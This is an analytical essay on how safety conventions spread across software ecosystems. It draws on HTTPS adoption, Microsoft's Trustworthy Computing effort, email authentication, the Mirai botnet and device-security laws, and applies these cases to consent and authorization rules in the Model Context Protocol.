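1. The convention is binding. Since the word MUST in a specification doesn't guarantee this, a better test is to remove the convention from a client or server and see whether widely used products refuse to connect.

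2. Other people can observe compliance. A customer or security researcher should be able to tell a compliant product from a non-compliant one without relying on its maker's word. Independent surveys that arrive at similar compliance rates would show that this is possible. A certificate from an evaluator whom the vendor chose and paid would be much less convincing.

3. Compliance is cheap for rivals compared with the value of compatibility. The relevant cost is the one that the complying company bears, including lost customers. If developers could switch the convention off without consequence but leave it on, it is probably cheap. If companies advertise ways around it, it probably isn't.

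4. Someone controls a chokepoint and will enforce the convention there. A chokepoint is a place that products must pass through to reach users, such as a game console whose owner decides which games may run on it. Anderson describes a case involving DVDs. Manufacturers who wanted to make compatible equipment had to accept a set of copyright protections, because access to the scrambling system came with those terms. Good evidence would be a record of products that the owner of the chokepoint turned away, especially products that it would have profited from admitting. A rule that the owner has never enforced shows only that it could act.

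5. Buyers or regulators reward the convention. If the rival in the example gained 4 in reputation instead of 1, it would adopt even the advisory convention. Contracts that require the convention, fines for ignoring it, or sales lost after a failure would all be evidence of a reward. Surveys in which customers say that they value safety are weaker, because saying so costs them nothing.

6. The convention arrives before the installed base hardens. To check this, one can compare the date of the rule with the number of products that already used the protocol. One can then see how many still follow the older version a year or two later. If new software has to keep accepting connections from old software that lacks the convention, the rule came late.

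A convention can spread without meeting all six conditions. If it is binding and easy to implement, rivals may adopt it even if no customer has asked for it. An advisory convention can also spread, but because the protocol doesn't enforce it, customers, regulators or the owner of a chokepoint must press rivals to comply, and they can do that only if they can observe compliance.

### Why similar behavior doesn't prove influence

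A safety convention can spread after one lab introduces it without that lab being the cause. Suppose that two years after a lab releases its protocol, every large rival asks users for permission before an agent sends an email. The lab may have caused this through lock-in or by setting an example, but its rivals may also have responded to the same customers, regulators or embarrassing accident. Or they could have thought of the idea independently, since computers were asking people to confirm file deletions long before anyone built AI agents.

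The worked example shows why these explanations are hard to tell apart. A rival that loses 3 by adding the permission prompt but gains 4 in reputation would add it with or without the lab's protocol, while a rival that gains just 1 would add it only because the protocol requires it. Users see the same prompt in both products, even though the lab changed only the second rival's behavior.

The safety conventions that a lab can most easily make binding are cheap to adopt and fairly popular. Rivals were also most likely to adopt these conventions anyway, so a list of conventions that spread will tend to exaggerate the lab's influence.

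Other companies introduced counterparts to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy soon after it appeared. They may have been imitating Anthropic, but they may also have faced the same pressure and responded more slowly, so the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's policy led to theirs.

Arbitrary details are better evidence of copying. Two keyboard makers could independently decide to put letters on the keys, but if both use the same odd top row, one very likely copied the other. Similarly, if a rival's consent screen repeats the lab's wording, permission categories or mistakes, the rival probably copied the lab. This shows only where the design came from, because without the lab the rival might have written a different prompt that protected users just as well.

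We can test whether a protocol changed what rivals do by comparing cases where it applied with cases where it didn't. A single product can provide both if its agent reaches some tools through the protocol and others through the company's own code. If the agent asks permission equally often for both, the company's general policy is the more likely explanation. If it asks only for tools reached through the protocol, the protocol may be responsible, though the company may simply trust its own tools more. The timing of changes within one company can help separate these explanations. If a company added permission prompts when it adopted the protocol and dropped them soon after the specification stopped requiring them, both changes would be hard to explain by customers or accidents alone.

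## When have dominant software companies forced safer defaults on everyone else?

Two well-documented cases are Google's use of its search engine and Chrome browser to push the web toward encrypted traffic, and Microsoft's campaign to secure Windows after 2002. Both companies changed settings for huge numbers of people who hadn't asked for it, long after their products had come to dominate the market.

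### How the web moved to HTTPS

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, has no encryption, so anyone on the network between a browser and a website, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter a page on the way. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and requires the site to present a certificate, which the browser uses to check that it has reached the right site. Certificates come from certificate authorities, organizations that browser makers trust to verify who controls a web address.

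Netscape, which made an early browser, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. As recently as 2015, browsers still loaded 55 to 70% of pages over plain HTTP, according to Chrome data cited by Aas, Barnes and colleagues in *Let's Encrypt*. The five largest certificate authorities then charged an average of $178 for a one-year certificate covering a single address. Administrators often needed more than an hour to install one and had to repeat the work every year or so. Website owners paid for the certificates and did the work, while much of the benefit went to visitors. Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, blamed the delay on technical complexity and adverse economic incentives.

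Pressure to encrypt web traffic began to grow in 2013, when leaked documents revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In August 2014, Google announced that its search engine would rank HTTPS sites slightly higher. By the end of that year, Google had also said that Chrome would eventually mark every plain HTTP site as not secure, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*.

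The cost of HTTPS then fell to almost nothing. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by a non-profit that people from Mozilla, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the University of Michigan helped set up, opened to the public on December 3, 2015. Its certificates are free, and a program on the website's server obtains and renews them automatically. This mattered most for small sites, many of which used hosting companies that offered no way to turn HTTPS on. Around 200 hosting companies, including Squarespace and WordPress, built Let's Encrypt into their services, and some of the largest turned HTTPS on for all their customers. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier* found that three hosting companies hosted 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates. For many small sites, then, the host was the first company to change the default,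 and the owner didn't have to do anything.

Meanwhile, browser makers had begun to restrict new features to HTTPS pages. One of these features was the service worker, a script that lets a website keep working offline.

The visible warnings came last. In January 2017 Chrome began to label HTTP pages "Not secure" if they had fields for passwords or card numbers, and Firefox introduced a similar warning. In October 2017 Chrome extended the label to any HTTP page where the user typed something, and to all HTTP pages in private browsing mode. From July 2018 it labeled every HTTP page.

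### How much did each cause contribute?

*Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, by Felt, Barnes and colleagues at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, gives the best picture of the middle of this process. It combines usage data from Chrome and Firefox with scans of websites. By February 2017, most desktop browsing in both browsers used HTTPS. The share of sites that sent visitors to HTTPS by default had risen from 24% to 44% in a year among 100 top websites outside Google, and from 5% to 10% in ten months among roughly a million sites.

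These percentages depend heavily on what one counts. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search Google, which uses HTTPS, and then visit the same nine HTTP sites. One opens each result in a new tab and makes 10% of her page loads over HTTPS. The other returns to Google after each site and makes 50%. Figures from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable, but the growth is far too large for the method of counting to explain. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts Chrome's share at 30 to 45% in 2015 and 95 to 99% around 2020, with little progress after that. Adoption is lower when counted by site. W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element* (2025) found that 87.6% of websites used HTTPS by default at the end of that year.

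The share of top sites with HTTPS by default nearly doubled in the year to February 2017. Chrome introduced its first label only weeks before the end of that period, so the labels can't have started this growth. Google had announced its plans much earlier, and some sites may have switched to HTTPS in anticipation, but nobody has measured how many.

Let's Encrypt did more for small sites than for large ones. In January 2019, about 35% of the HTTPS sites among the million most popular used it, but none of the top 100 did. It secured under 4% of new encrypted connections made by users of Firefox's test version, so it can't directly account for most of the growth in pages viewed over HTTPS. Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 long-lived, popular sites. Of these, 62,142 had no HTTPS in 2015 and 20,362 had none in January 2019, so at least 41,780 had switched. Only 30,229 of the tracked sites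 used Let's Encrypt by then, so it supplied certificates for at most 72% of the sites that switched. The true share is probably well below that, because many popular sites moved to Let's Encrypt from another certificate authority.

This calculation counts only which authorities issued the certificates. A free competitor may also have pushed other authorities and hosting companies to stop charging. Josh Aas, who runs Let's Encrypt, told the security news site Threatpost that his organization couldn't take all the credit, but that it was no coincidence adoption "exploded" in the month it launched. Felt and colleagues describe fairly consistent growth in Chrome since July 2014, about a year and a half before the launch, which fits less well with a surge at launch.

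The evidence that favoring HTTPS sites in Google's search ranking increased adoption is even weaker. Google called HTTPS "a very lightweight signal", and *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues at Mozilla, only presumes that it helped.

Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among top sites to public demand and to the features that required it, and the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms. This explanation is plausible and fits the data on who used which certificates. But they had worked to promote HTTPS, and one of them, Richard Barnes, also helped build Let's Encrypt. They didn't test their explanation against what would have happened otherwise. The browser labels of 2017 and 2018 probably moved many of the remaining sites to HTTPS, since owners don't like having their sites marked insecure. The evidence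 for that is mostly timing, though, and certificates also became easier to get over the same years.

### The default warning arrived in 2026

Users see a label only after the browser has connected to the site. In 2022 Chrome added an optional setting that asks for the user's permission before connecting to a site without HTTPS. In October 2025 Google promised to make this the default for public sites a year later, in Chrome 154.

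Google kept the promise. The Chinese technology news report *谷歌 Chrome 154 浏览器发布* (IT之家) dates the stable release of version 154 to September 22, 2026. On October 21, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed for Google in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that the protection was on by default for all users. Users can still continue to the site or turn the setting off, and Chrome doesn't ask again about a site unless the user has stayed away for at least two weeks. The default setting also exempts private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which a trusted certificate is hard to get.

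Google waited to show everyone Chrome's permission prompt for insecure sites until the prompt would be rare. Thompson and colleagues wrote that a warning on every HTTP page would be quite disruptive even at 95% HTTPS adoption, because most users still visited such pages regularly. Before the launch, Google tried the setting on a small percentage of users and found that the median user saw less than one warning a week. Early data from the full release, reported in Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a week and fewer than 1% see three or more. Agents are in a very different position if their users face hundreds of approvals in a session.

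Some site owners resent the pressure to switch to HTTPS. In Scripting News' *Let me say this* (2026), the blogger Dave Winer argues that converting a site is much harder than people suppose, because a page that uses HTTPS must load everything it includes over HTTPS too. He has a large archive and limited time, and he sees no guarantee that Google won't invent another requirement afterwards. HTTP is still unsafe, but the work of converting falls on site owners, not the browser's maker. Small publishers had no say in the rule, and an old archive left on HTTP can lose readers even if nobody ever attacks it.

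### Microsoft after the worms

Microsoft had dominated personal computing for years when a series of attacks made Windows notorious for poor security. The "I Love You" worm spread by email in 2000, and Code Red and Nimda exploited Microsoft's web server in 2001. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names these three attacks as the background to the company's Trustworthy Computing initiative.

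In December 2001, the security engineer Michael Howard spent two hours explaining software vulnerabilities to Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, and gave him a book on writing secure code, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On January 15, 2002, Gates emailed every full-time employee to announce the Trustworthy Computing initiative. He wrote that when the company had to choose between adding features and fixing security, it should choose security. Only weeks earlier, Anderson had called the opposite priority rational for a platform vendor.

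Outsiders had reason to doubt Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing initiative. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, though he thought it was more likely to succeed because it came from top management. The Register, a technology news site, remarked that Microsoft had needed years of public humiliation before it stopped its email program, Outlook, from launching malicious attachments automatically. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging the company by what it shipped.

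The first visible result was a halt in development. *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a USENIX conference slide, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 Microsoft programmers would stop development for February 2002 to train in security. Halting that much work is expensive, which makes it better evidence of commitment than the memo. Microsoft later turned the lessons into the Security Development Lifecycle, which its product teams had to follow from 2004. Before writing code, a team works out how an attacker might abuse the design. It then avoids functions known to be dangerous, tests the program with malformed input, and has it reviewed for security before release.

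Better code in new products did little to protect the copies of Windows already in use. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched six months earlier. That August the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month before. In both cases, many customers hadn't installed the patch.

Microsoft shipped Windows XP with its firewall, which blocks unexpected connections from the network, switched off. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, switched it on by default and urged users to let Windows install patches automatically. Other companies had to adjust because some of their programs relied on incoming connections and stopped working until the user allowed those connections. The firewall change is the part of Microsoft's campaign that most resembles Chrome's warnings, because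 it affected everyone who wrote software for Windows, while the development lifecycle governed Microsoft's own programmers.

### What the vulnerability counts show

As evidence of improvement, Microsoft usually compares Windows XP, released before Gates's memo, with Windows Vista, the first consumer version to go through the whole lifecycle. Jeff Jones, a Microsoft security strategist, counted 119 vulnerabilities disclosed in XP's first year on sale and 66 in Vista's, a drop of 45%.

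The comparison favors the lifecycle, but it is only a rough measure of safety. A count of disclosed flaws depends on how hard people look for them, and Vista had fewer users in its first year than Microsoft had hoped, so attackers had less reason to look. But researchers had much better tools in 2007 than in 2001, which should have raised Vista's count. The total also counts a trivial flaw the same as one that lets a worm in, and it came from Microsoft itself. The security experts quoted in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing*, some from outside Microsoft, agreed after ten years that Windows had become harder to compromise. Their view is consistent with the counts, but neither shows how much of the improvement came from the lifecycle rather than the firewall, automatic patching or other changes in the same years.

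### Did the priority last?

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's online mail service. They used a stolen cryptographic key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, to forge the tokens that prove a user has signed in. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private experts that studied major incidents, blamed the intrusion on a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The board recalled Gates's instruction to choose security over features and concluded that the company had drifted from it.

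A count of flaws in Windows would not have revealed this, because Microsoft's business had moved to online services, where customers can't inspect how the company stores its keys. The firewall stayed on throughout because it was a setting in a product that hundreds of millions of people ran, but the priority on security that led to it depended on managers choosing it again for each new product.

Microsoft had started its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the intrusion but before the board reported. In May 2024 it told employees to put security above everything else and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. That September it said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. These commitments are substantial, but they show effort rather than results, and the figures are Microsoft's own. In July 2025 attackers broke into many organizations'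 SharePoint servers through flaws that Microsoft's first patches hadn't completely fixed. One such episode doesn't show that the program failed, but outside assessments have been harder to get since the government dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

The two campaigns began 21 years apart, each after an embarrassing failure, so they are weak evidence that a company's stated priority will protect users between failures.

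### A chokepoint can make up for a late start

Both cases fail the timing condition, one of the six under which a first mover's convention tends to spread. Google and Microsoft acted after the existing defaults were entrenched, and they succeeded largely because they could change those defaults through updates to Chrome and Windows on machines already in use. Large email providers later used a similar position to impose checks on senders.

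HTTPS did well on most of the others. Anyone can test whether a site supports it, and after 2015 compliance cost little. Sites that adopted it gained modestly in search results and in customers' confidence. HTTPS was never fully binding, since a plain HTTP site still loads in Chrome today. Browsers strictly required it only for certain features, and Felt and colleagues credit that requirement with part of the growth among top sites. The rest came from making insecure sites slightly unpleasant to visit, which a company can do only if the visitors use its browser.

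Microsoft's security practices held up better where outsiders could check them. Anyone could confirm that the firewall was on, and programs that needed incoming connections had to accommodate it. Teams' adherence to the development lifecycle and the company's protection of a signing key both decayed, and customers had no way to check either.

### Does late enforcement justify an early start?

A supporter of Anthropic's argument could conclude from these cases that a safety-focused lab should build popular infrastructure now, accept weak conventions at first, and tighten them once others depend on the infrastructure. Google could push the web towards HTTPS because it had spent years building a popular browser and search engine, and Microsoft could protect XP's users because it had already attracted them. Strict security at the start might have kept both companies from reaching that position,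 on Anderson's account of platform markets. This strategy would explain why a lab might sincerely care about safety and still ship an advisory rule.

A supporter of stricter rules might accept the first half of that lesson but doubt the second, because success came from controlling a product. Netscape introduced HTTPS, but it had lost the browser market long before anyone enforced the protocol, as Google later did. Anthropic has similar control only over its own applications and the directory of servers it offers to Claude's users. It has given the Model Context Protocol to a foundation, and it can't send an update that makes a rival's agent ask for permission. Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025) noted that other browsers already offered modes like Chrome's, but that Chrome's default was significant because of its scale. By the same reasoning,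 the companies with the most widely used agents will have the most power over consent defaults, whoever wrote the protocol.

Waiting also leaves users exposed to harm. They spent two decades on a mostly unencrypted web, and several worms hit Windows customers before Microsoft turned on a firewall it had already written. A lab that plans to tighten its conventions later should consider the harm done in the meantime, and the chance that it never gains enough control to tighten them or loses interest once it does.

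Let's Encrypt offers a different model. The non-profit behind it spent about $3 million in 2018 and had no browser, search engine or operating system. It still needed help from companies that did, since its certificates would have been useless if browsers had rejected them, and it first gained their trust through an agreement with an established certificate authority. But it didn't have to beat Google to the market. It removed much of the cost and work of securing a website by automating certificates and giving them away, which made it much easier for those companies to require encryption.

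## What happened when insecure protocols and devices spread first?

Google and Microsoft could repair insecure defaults because they controlled a browser and an operating system. No company controlled email as it spread, and dozens of manufacturers made the internet-connected cameras and routers that criminals later used in attacks. Both email and these devices spread before they were secure, and outsiders had to force the repairs years later.

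### Why early email trusted every sender

Mail servers pass messages to one another through SMTP. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) gives the protocol's objective as transferring mail "reliably and efficiently". The sending server opens a connection, gives its name, states who the message is from, names each recipient and sends the text. The receiving server answers each step with a code.

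The receiving server checks the recipients. In one of Postel's examples, it accepts a message for Jones and Brown but refuses it for Green, who has no mailbox there. The server doesn't check the sender. Servers use the sender's stated address to report delivery problems, and the "From" line that the reader sees is part of the text. A false sender address doesn't stop delivery, so anyone who could connect to a mail server could claim to be anyone else. The text also traveled unencrypted, so anyone on the network along the way could read it.

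This design was sensible for its first users. The internet was then mainly an academic tool, as *Cybersecurity as a Service* (2024) points out, and few people on it had a reason to forge mail. Postel also wanted servers to relay messages between networks that had no direct connection. A relay sends mail for people at other organizations, so limiting each server to its own users' mail would have broken one of SMTP's main features. The domain name system, which stores the records used in today's sender checks, did not exist yet.

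### The optional repairs

STARTTLS, specified in its current form in 2002, lets two mail servers start an ordinary connection and then switch to an encrypted one. The receiving server announces that it supports encryption, the sending server replies with the command STARTTLS, and the two agree on keys before any mail passes. If the announcement is missing or the switch fails, the sender normally delivers the message unencrypted, which engineers call "failing open". This allowed administrators to adopt encryption one server at a time without losing mail, but an attacker who could make the switch fail could read the messages.

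Three later additions deal with forged senders:

- SPF checks whether the server delivering a message is on a list published by the sender's domain.
- DKIM checks a digital signature, which shows that a particular domain vouches for the message and that nobody has altered it since.
- DMARC checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and gives the domain owner's wishes for messages that fail.

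All of these were optional. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian et al., 2015) measured how widely they had spread by April 2015, using more than a year of Gmail's traffic and a scan of the mail servers of the million most popular websites.

| Repair | Mail arriving at Gmail | Popular domains with mail |
|---|---|---|
| STARTTLS | 60% encrypted | 82% support it |
| SPF | 92% passed | 47% publish a list |
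| DKIM | 83% signed | Not measurable |
| DMARC | 26% from domains with a policy | 1.1% publish a policy |

Sender checks cover a much larger share of mail than of domains because a few large providers send most of the mail. Those providers could also increase encryption quickly. Between May 10 and May 30, 2014, the encrypted share of Gmail's outgoing mail rose from 47% to 71%, probably because Yahoo and Microsoft's Outlook had turned on STARTTLS. Smaller organizations depended more on their software's defaults. Postfix and qmail, which together ran nearly 35% of the mail servers that Durumeric and colleagues could identify, sent all mail unencrypted unless an administrator changed the settings.

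Many domains that had adopted SPF got little protection from it. Only about a fifth of all domains with SPF were set up to request that recipients reject mail from unlisted servers, and 29% had lists that authorized tens of thousands of IP addresses to send mail for the domain.

Failing open caused trouble too. Durumeric and colleagues found 41,405 mail servers whose STARTTLS messages something on the network had apparently corrupted, so mail went unencrypted. This affected 96% of the messages sent from Tunisia to Gmail. Some administrators may have disabled encryption themselves by installing a security product, since Cisco advertised firewalls that overwrote the STARTTLS command to inspect mail for attacks.

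Voluntary adoption of SPF grew slowly, from 37% to 54% of the million most popular domains in surveys conducted between 2014 and 2018, according to *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025).

Some major email providers still fail open in 2026. In *They Will See Johnny's Message*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) ran a mail server that accepted unencrypted mail and post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers, but no older encryption. Six of the eight email providers they tested couldn't set up an encrypted connection with it, and four of those six then sent the message in plain text. The test was deliberately harsh, since ordinary servers also accept older encryption, but it shows that major senders still put delivery ahead of secrecy. Support for post-quantum encryption also depends largely on one company, as Google handles incoming mail for about 87% of the domains whose servers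 support it.

### What changed in 2024

In October 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them from February 2024. HKCERT's *Google now blocks spoofed emails for better phishing protection* reports that these bulk senders needed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and had to keep their spam rate below 0.3%. They also had to let people unsubscribe with one click. That December, Google's *Email sender guidelines* added an encrypted connection to the requirements. Yahoo imposed similar rules at the same time.

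Google tightened enforcement gradually. It began with temporary errors on a small share of non-compliant messages and planned to start rejecting some of them in April 2024, according to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections.

The effect was large, at least on Google's own figures. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail, and Kumaran reported that unauthenticated messages reaching users then fell by 75%. After the 2024 rules, Google reported a 65% reduction and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages sent that year. Forbes and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* relayed these numbers, and Valimail sells authentication services. If the percentage and the total describe the same mail,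 senders still sent about 140 billion unauthenticated messages. Even so, the slow voluntary adoption of the previous decade can't easily explain such a steep fall.

SPF, DKIM and DMARC had existed for years before Google and Yahoo required them. A company that ignored the rules could still run a mail server that fully complied with Postel's protocol, SMTP, but it risked losing access to Gmail's users. Google neither wrote nor owns SMTP, but it could impose the rules because so many people read their mail on its servers.

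The rules don't stop all fraud. Authentication shows which domain sent a message, but a criminal can register a domain and authenticate mail from it. Google also accepts a DMARC policy in which the domain owner asks recipients to take no action against messages that fail.

### A botnet built from factory passwords

Connected devices caused problems more quickly. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by an attacker, that infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours in August 2016. Most of the identified devices were security cameras, video recorders and home routers.

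Mirai used a crude method to spread. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. Many were factory settings, such as "123456" for one brand of camera and "888888" for a brand of video recorder. If a login worked, a separate server installed Mirai on the new device, which then began its own search. Restarting a device removed the infection, but Mirai could log in again if the password stayed the same.

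The Mirai botnet took over devices through their factory passwords, and its size held fairly steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It reached its often-quoted peak of 600,000 at the end of November 2016, after a new variant began exploiting a software flaw in home routers. Better passwords would have protected most of the devices Mirai infected before that variant appeared, but would not alone have prevented the peak.

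The botnet's operators used it to flood targets with traffic. In September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of earlier attacks on the site. In October they attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many people lost access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks in about five months. They suspect the attackers of Dyn were targeting gaming services and disrupted the other sites by accident.

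The people who could have prevented these attacks did not bear the damage. Within weeks, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *We Need to Save the Internet from the Internet of Things* (2016) that the owners of the hijacked cameras didn't care, because the cameras had been cheap and still worked, and that the sellers didn't care, because they had moved on to newer models. Krebs and Dyn bore the damage, though they had neither bought nor sold the cameras. Economists call such a cost an externality, and Schneier compared it to pollution.

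Shoppers had little reason to pay more for a secure camera to protect a stranger's website, so even a label showing exactly how secure each camera was would not have helped Krebs much. In Anderson's used-car example, by contrast, buyers would pay for quality if they could recognize it.

One Mirai episode suggests that companies act faster when their own customers suffer. The router exploit of November 2016 caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, the German phone company, which quickly sent a fix to its customers' routers by automatic update. Antonakakis and colleagues think the fix best explains why infections fell after the peak. Customers complain to Deutsche Telekom when they lose internet access, but they may never notice that a camera they own has been hijacked.

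### The law steps in

Schneier concluded that only governments could fix the problem, and in November 2016 he proposed minimum security standards for manufacturers. California's law on connected devices, in force since 2020, encouraged manufacturers to use unique passwords. The UK went further with the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose duties for consumer devices took effect on April 29, 2024. Every password must now be unique to the device or chosen by the user, and manufacturers must publish a contact for reports of security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. Penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

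The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products, including software, but most of it does not yet apply. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Separate EU rules have, since August 2025, required internet-connected wireless devices to avoid harming the network.

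The British password rule bans the weakness that Mirai first used, but the law would not have ruled out the router flaw behind Mirai's peak. A manufacturer can also comply by announcing that it will provide updates for only a very short period. Rules elsewhere have more gaps. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes American coverage as inconsistent, with wide discretion left to manufacturers.

### How long the repairs took

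| Weakness | In use from | Fix available | Who enforced a fix, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted mail between servers | 1982 | 2002 | Google, for mail to Gmail, from 2024 |
| Forged email senders | 1982 | 2006 (SPF) to 2013 (DMARC) | Google and Yahoo, for bulk senders, from 2024 |
| Shared factory passwords | 2012 or earlier | From the start | Lawmakers in California from 2020 and the UK from 2024 |

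Email's delay was about 11 years, counting from when DMARC completed the set of sender checks to when Google and Yahoo enforced them. Counting from 1982 gives 42 years, which exaggerates the failure because forgery did little harm on a small academic network. The delay for device passwords is about as long. In 2012 the Carna botnet took over 420,000 devices through default passwords, which gave manufacturers four years' warning before Mirai. The UK's rule came 12 years after Carna.

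The pressure to fix insecure email and devices came from organizations that could shut non-compliant products out of something valuable, whether Gmail's inboxes or the British market, rather than from SMTP's designers or most device makers.

### Do insecure defaults harden?

Email is good evidence that an insecure protocol is hard to secure once it has spread. In April 2015, 40% of connections bringing mail to Gmail were still unencrypted, so refusing such mail would have cut Gmail users off from much of their correspondence. Durumeric and colleagues concluded that providers couldn't require encryption until nearly everyone supported it.

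A stricter rule would also have broken far less in 1982, before people had built so many services on the protocol's loose rules. Mailing lists, for example, often alter messages before passing them on, which invalidates the DKIM signature. When Yahoo used a DMARC policy in 2014 to tell other providers to reject unauthenticated mail from its domain, it disrupted legitimate services and drew many complaints.

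But an early builder can prevent only the problems it understands, and nobody could have written that rule in 1982. SPF needs domain records that did not exist then, and it addresses a kind of abuse that early users had hardly seen.

Factory passwords persisted because makers had no reason to change them, not because of lock-in. No other product depends on a camera's password being "123456", so its maker could have changed the password in the next production run without breaking anything. Cameras already sold with the old passwords also stayed in use for years.

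Acting early therefore matters most when the weakness is in something that other companies' products have to match. For agent infrastructure, that means the messages that clients and servers exchange, including any proof that a user has consented. The permission prompt is more like the camera's password. The maker of a host can add or remove it in any update, so being early gives less of an advantage.

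### Did openness and low cost keep security out?

SMTP spread partly because anyone could set up a mail server and reach all the others without asking permission, but this openness also let forgers send mail. *Cybersecurity as a Service* suggests that email may owe its success in business to SMTP's simplicity. That conjecture can't be tested directly, but two other cases support it. RADIUS succeeded over a rival that had encryption. End-to-end encryption, which hides a message even from the mail servers, requires both correspondents to set up keys, and users had encrypted just 0.06% of emails in measurements cited by Park and colleagues.

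Email could stay open and still have some safeguards, though. By 2015, Postfix and Microsoft's Exchange created their own certificates during installation, so they could receive encrypted mail without any work by the administrator. Such a certificate doesn't prove the server's identity, but the encryption keeps someone who only listens to the connection from reading the mail. This default didn't make a server harder to run or stop it from accepting mail from strangers.

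Price is also a poor excuse for the default passwords that Mirai exploited. Thin margins may explain why cheap cameras lacked automatic updates, which cost money for as long as a product is in use, but a unique password printed on a label costs very little.

The history of email is therefore a reason to doubt that a young protocol can spread quickly if it refuses everyone who lacks strong protection. Requiring proof of consent for every tool call would be like refusing unauthenticated mail in 1982, since it would shut out developers who hadn't yet built a way to supply the proof. But that history is a much weaker reason to omit safeguards that developers get by leaving the defaults alone, such as narrow starting permissions in a software kit, because these wouldn't shut anyone out.

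An early builder can also leave room for stricter rules later. SMTP originally gave receiving servers no way to require encryption, and users couldn't see whether a message had been sent securely. Engineers have since added ways for a domain to require encryption, but they had to persuade operators of existing mail systems to adopt them. Including such an option from the start would impose little burden, because nobody would have to use it until they were ready. But the option has little effect by itself. DMARC let domain owners ask receiving servers to reject forged mail, and in 2015 only 0.2% of popular domains used it to do so.

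## How has security in the Model Context Protocol specification changed since 2024?

Anthropic released MCP with a list of consent principles but no authorization system. The maintainers have since published four more revisions of the specification, named by date (2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28), and added detailed rules on how a server checks whether a program may use it. They changed much less of the guidance in the first revision, 2024-11-05, on what hosts should do before an agent acts.

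### Consent principles in lower case

The first Model Context Protocol specification warned that the protocol gives AI applications access to arbitrary data and lets them run code. Under its principles, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Hosts had to obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or invoking any tool, and they could not pass data on without consent. Users also had to approve every sampling request, which let a server use the host's AI model to generate text.

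The consent principles are not strict rules, even though they sound like it. They are written in lower case, and MUST and SHOULD have their technical meanings only in capitals. Below the principles, Anthropic conceded that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and wrote that developers SHOULD build robust consent flows into their applications. The separate rule that a person be able to deny a tool call also used SHOULD, not MUST.

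Every consent rule in the first revision was therefore advisory in both wording and effect. A host sent the server the same message whether or not it had asked the user before a tool call.

### No authorization at launch

At launch, authentication (establishing who is making a request) and authorization (deciding what the requester may do) were "not currently part of the core MCP specification", according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024). The maintainers were considering how to add them, and clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

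This mattered less in the early days, when, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users downloaded a server and ran it on their own machines. But a server on the internet can receive requests from anyone, so it has to check whose calendar a caller may open. If every company invented its own sign-in method, developers would again have to write custom code for each connection, which was the problem MCP was supposed to solve.

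In January 2025, a project member who posts as dsp-ant (2025), apparently MCP's co-creator David Soria Parra, proposed adopting OAuth and making authentication "optional but standardized". Under the proposal, an MCP server would both hold the data and act as the authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens. OAuth normally separates these jobs, and one reviewer, Jared Hanson, objected to combining them. He recommended that an MCP server only hold the data and check tokens, and that any connection from it to another company's service use a separate set of tokens.

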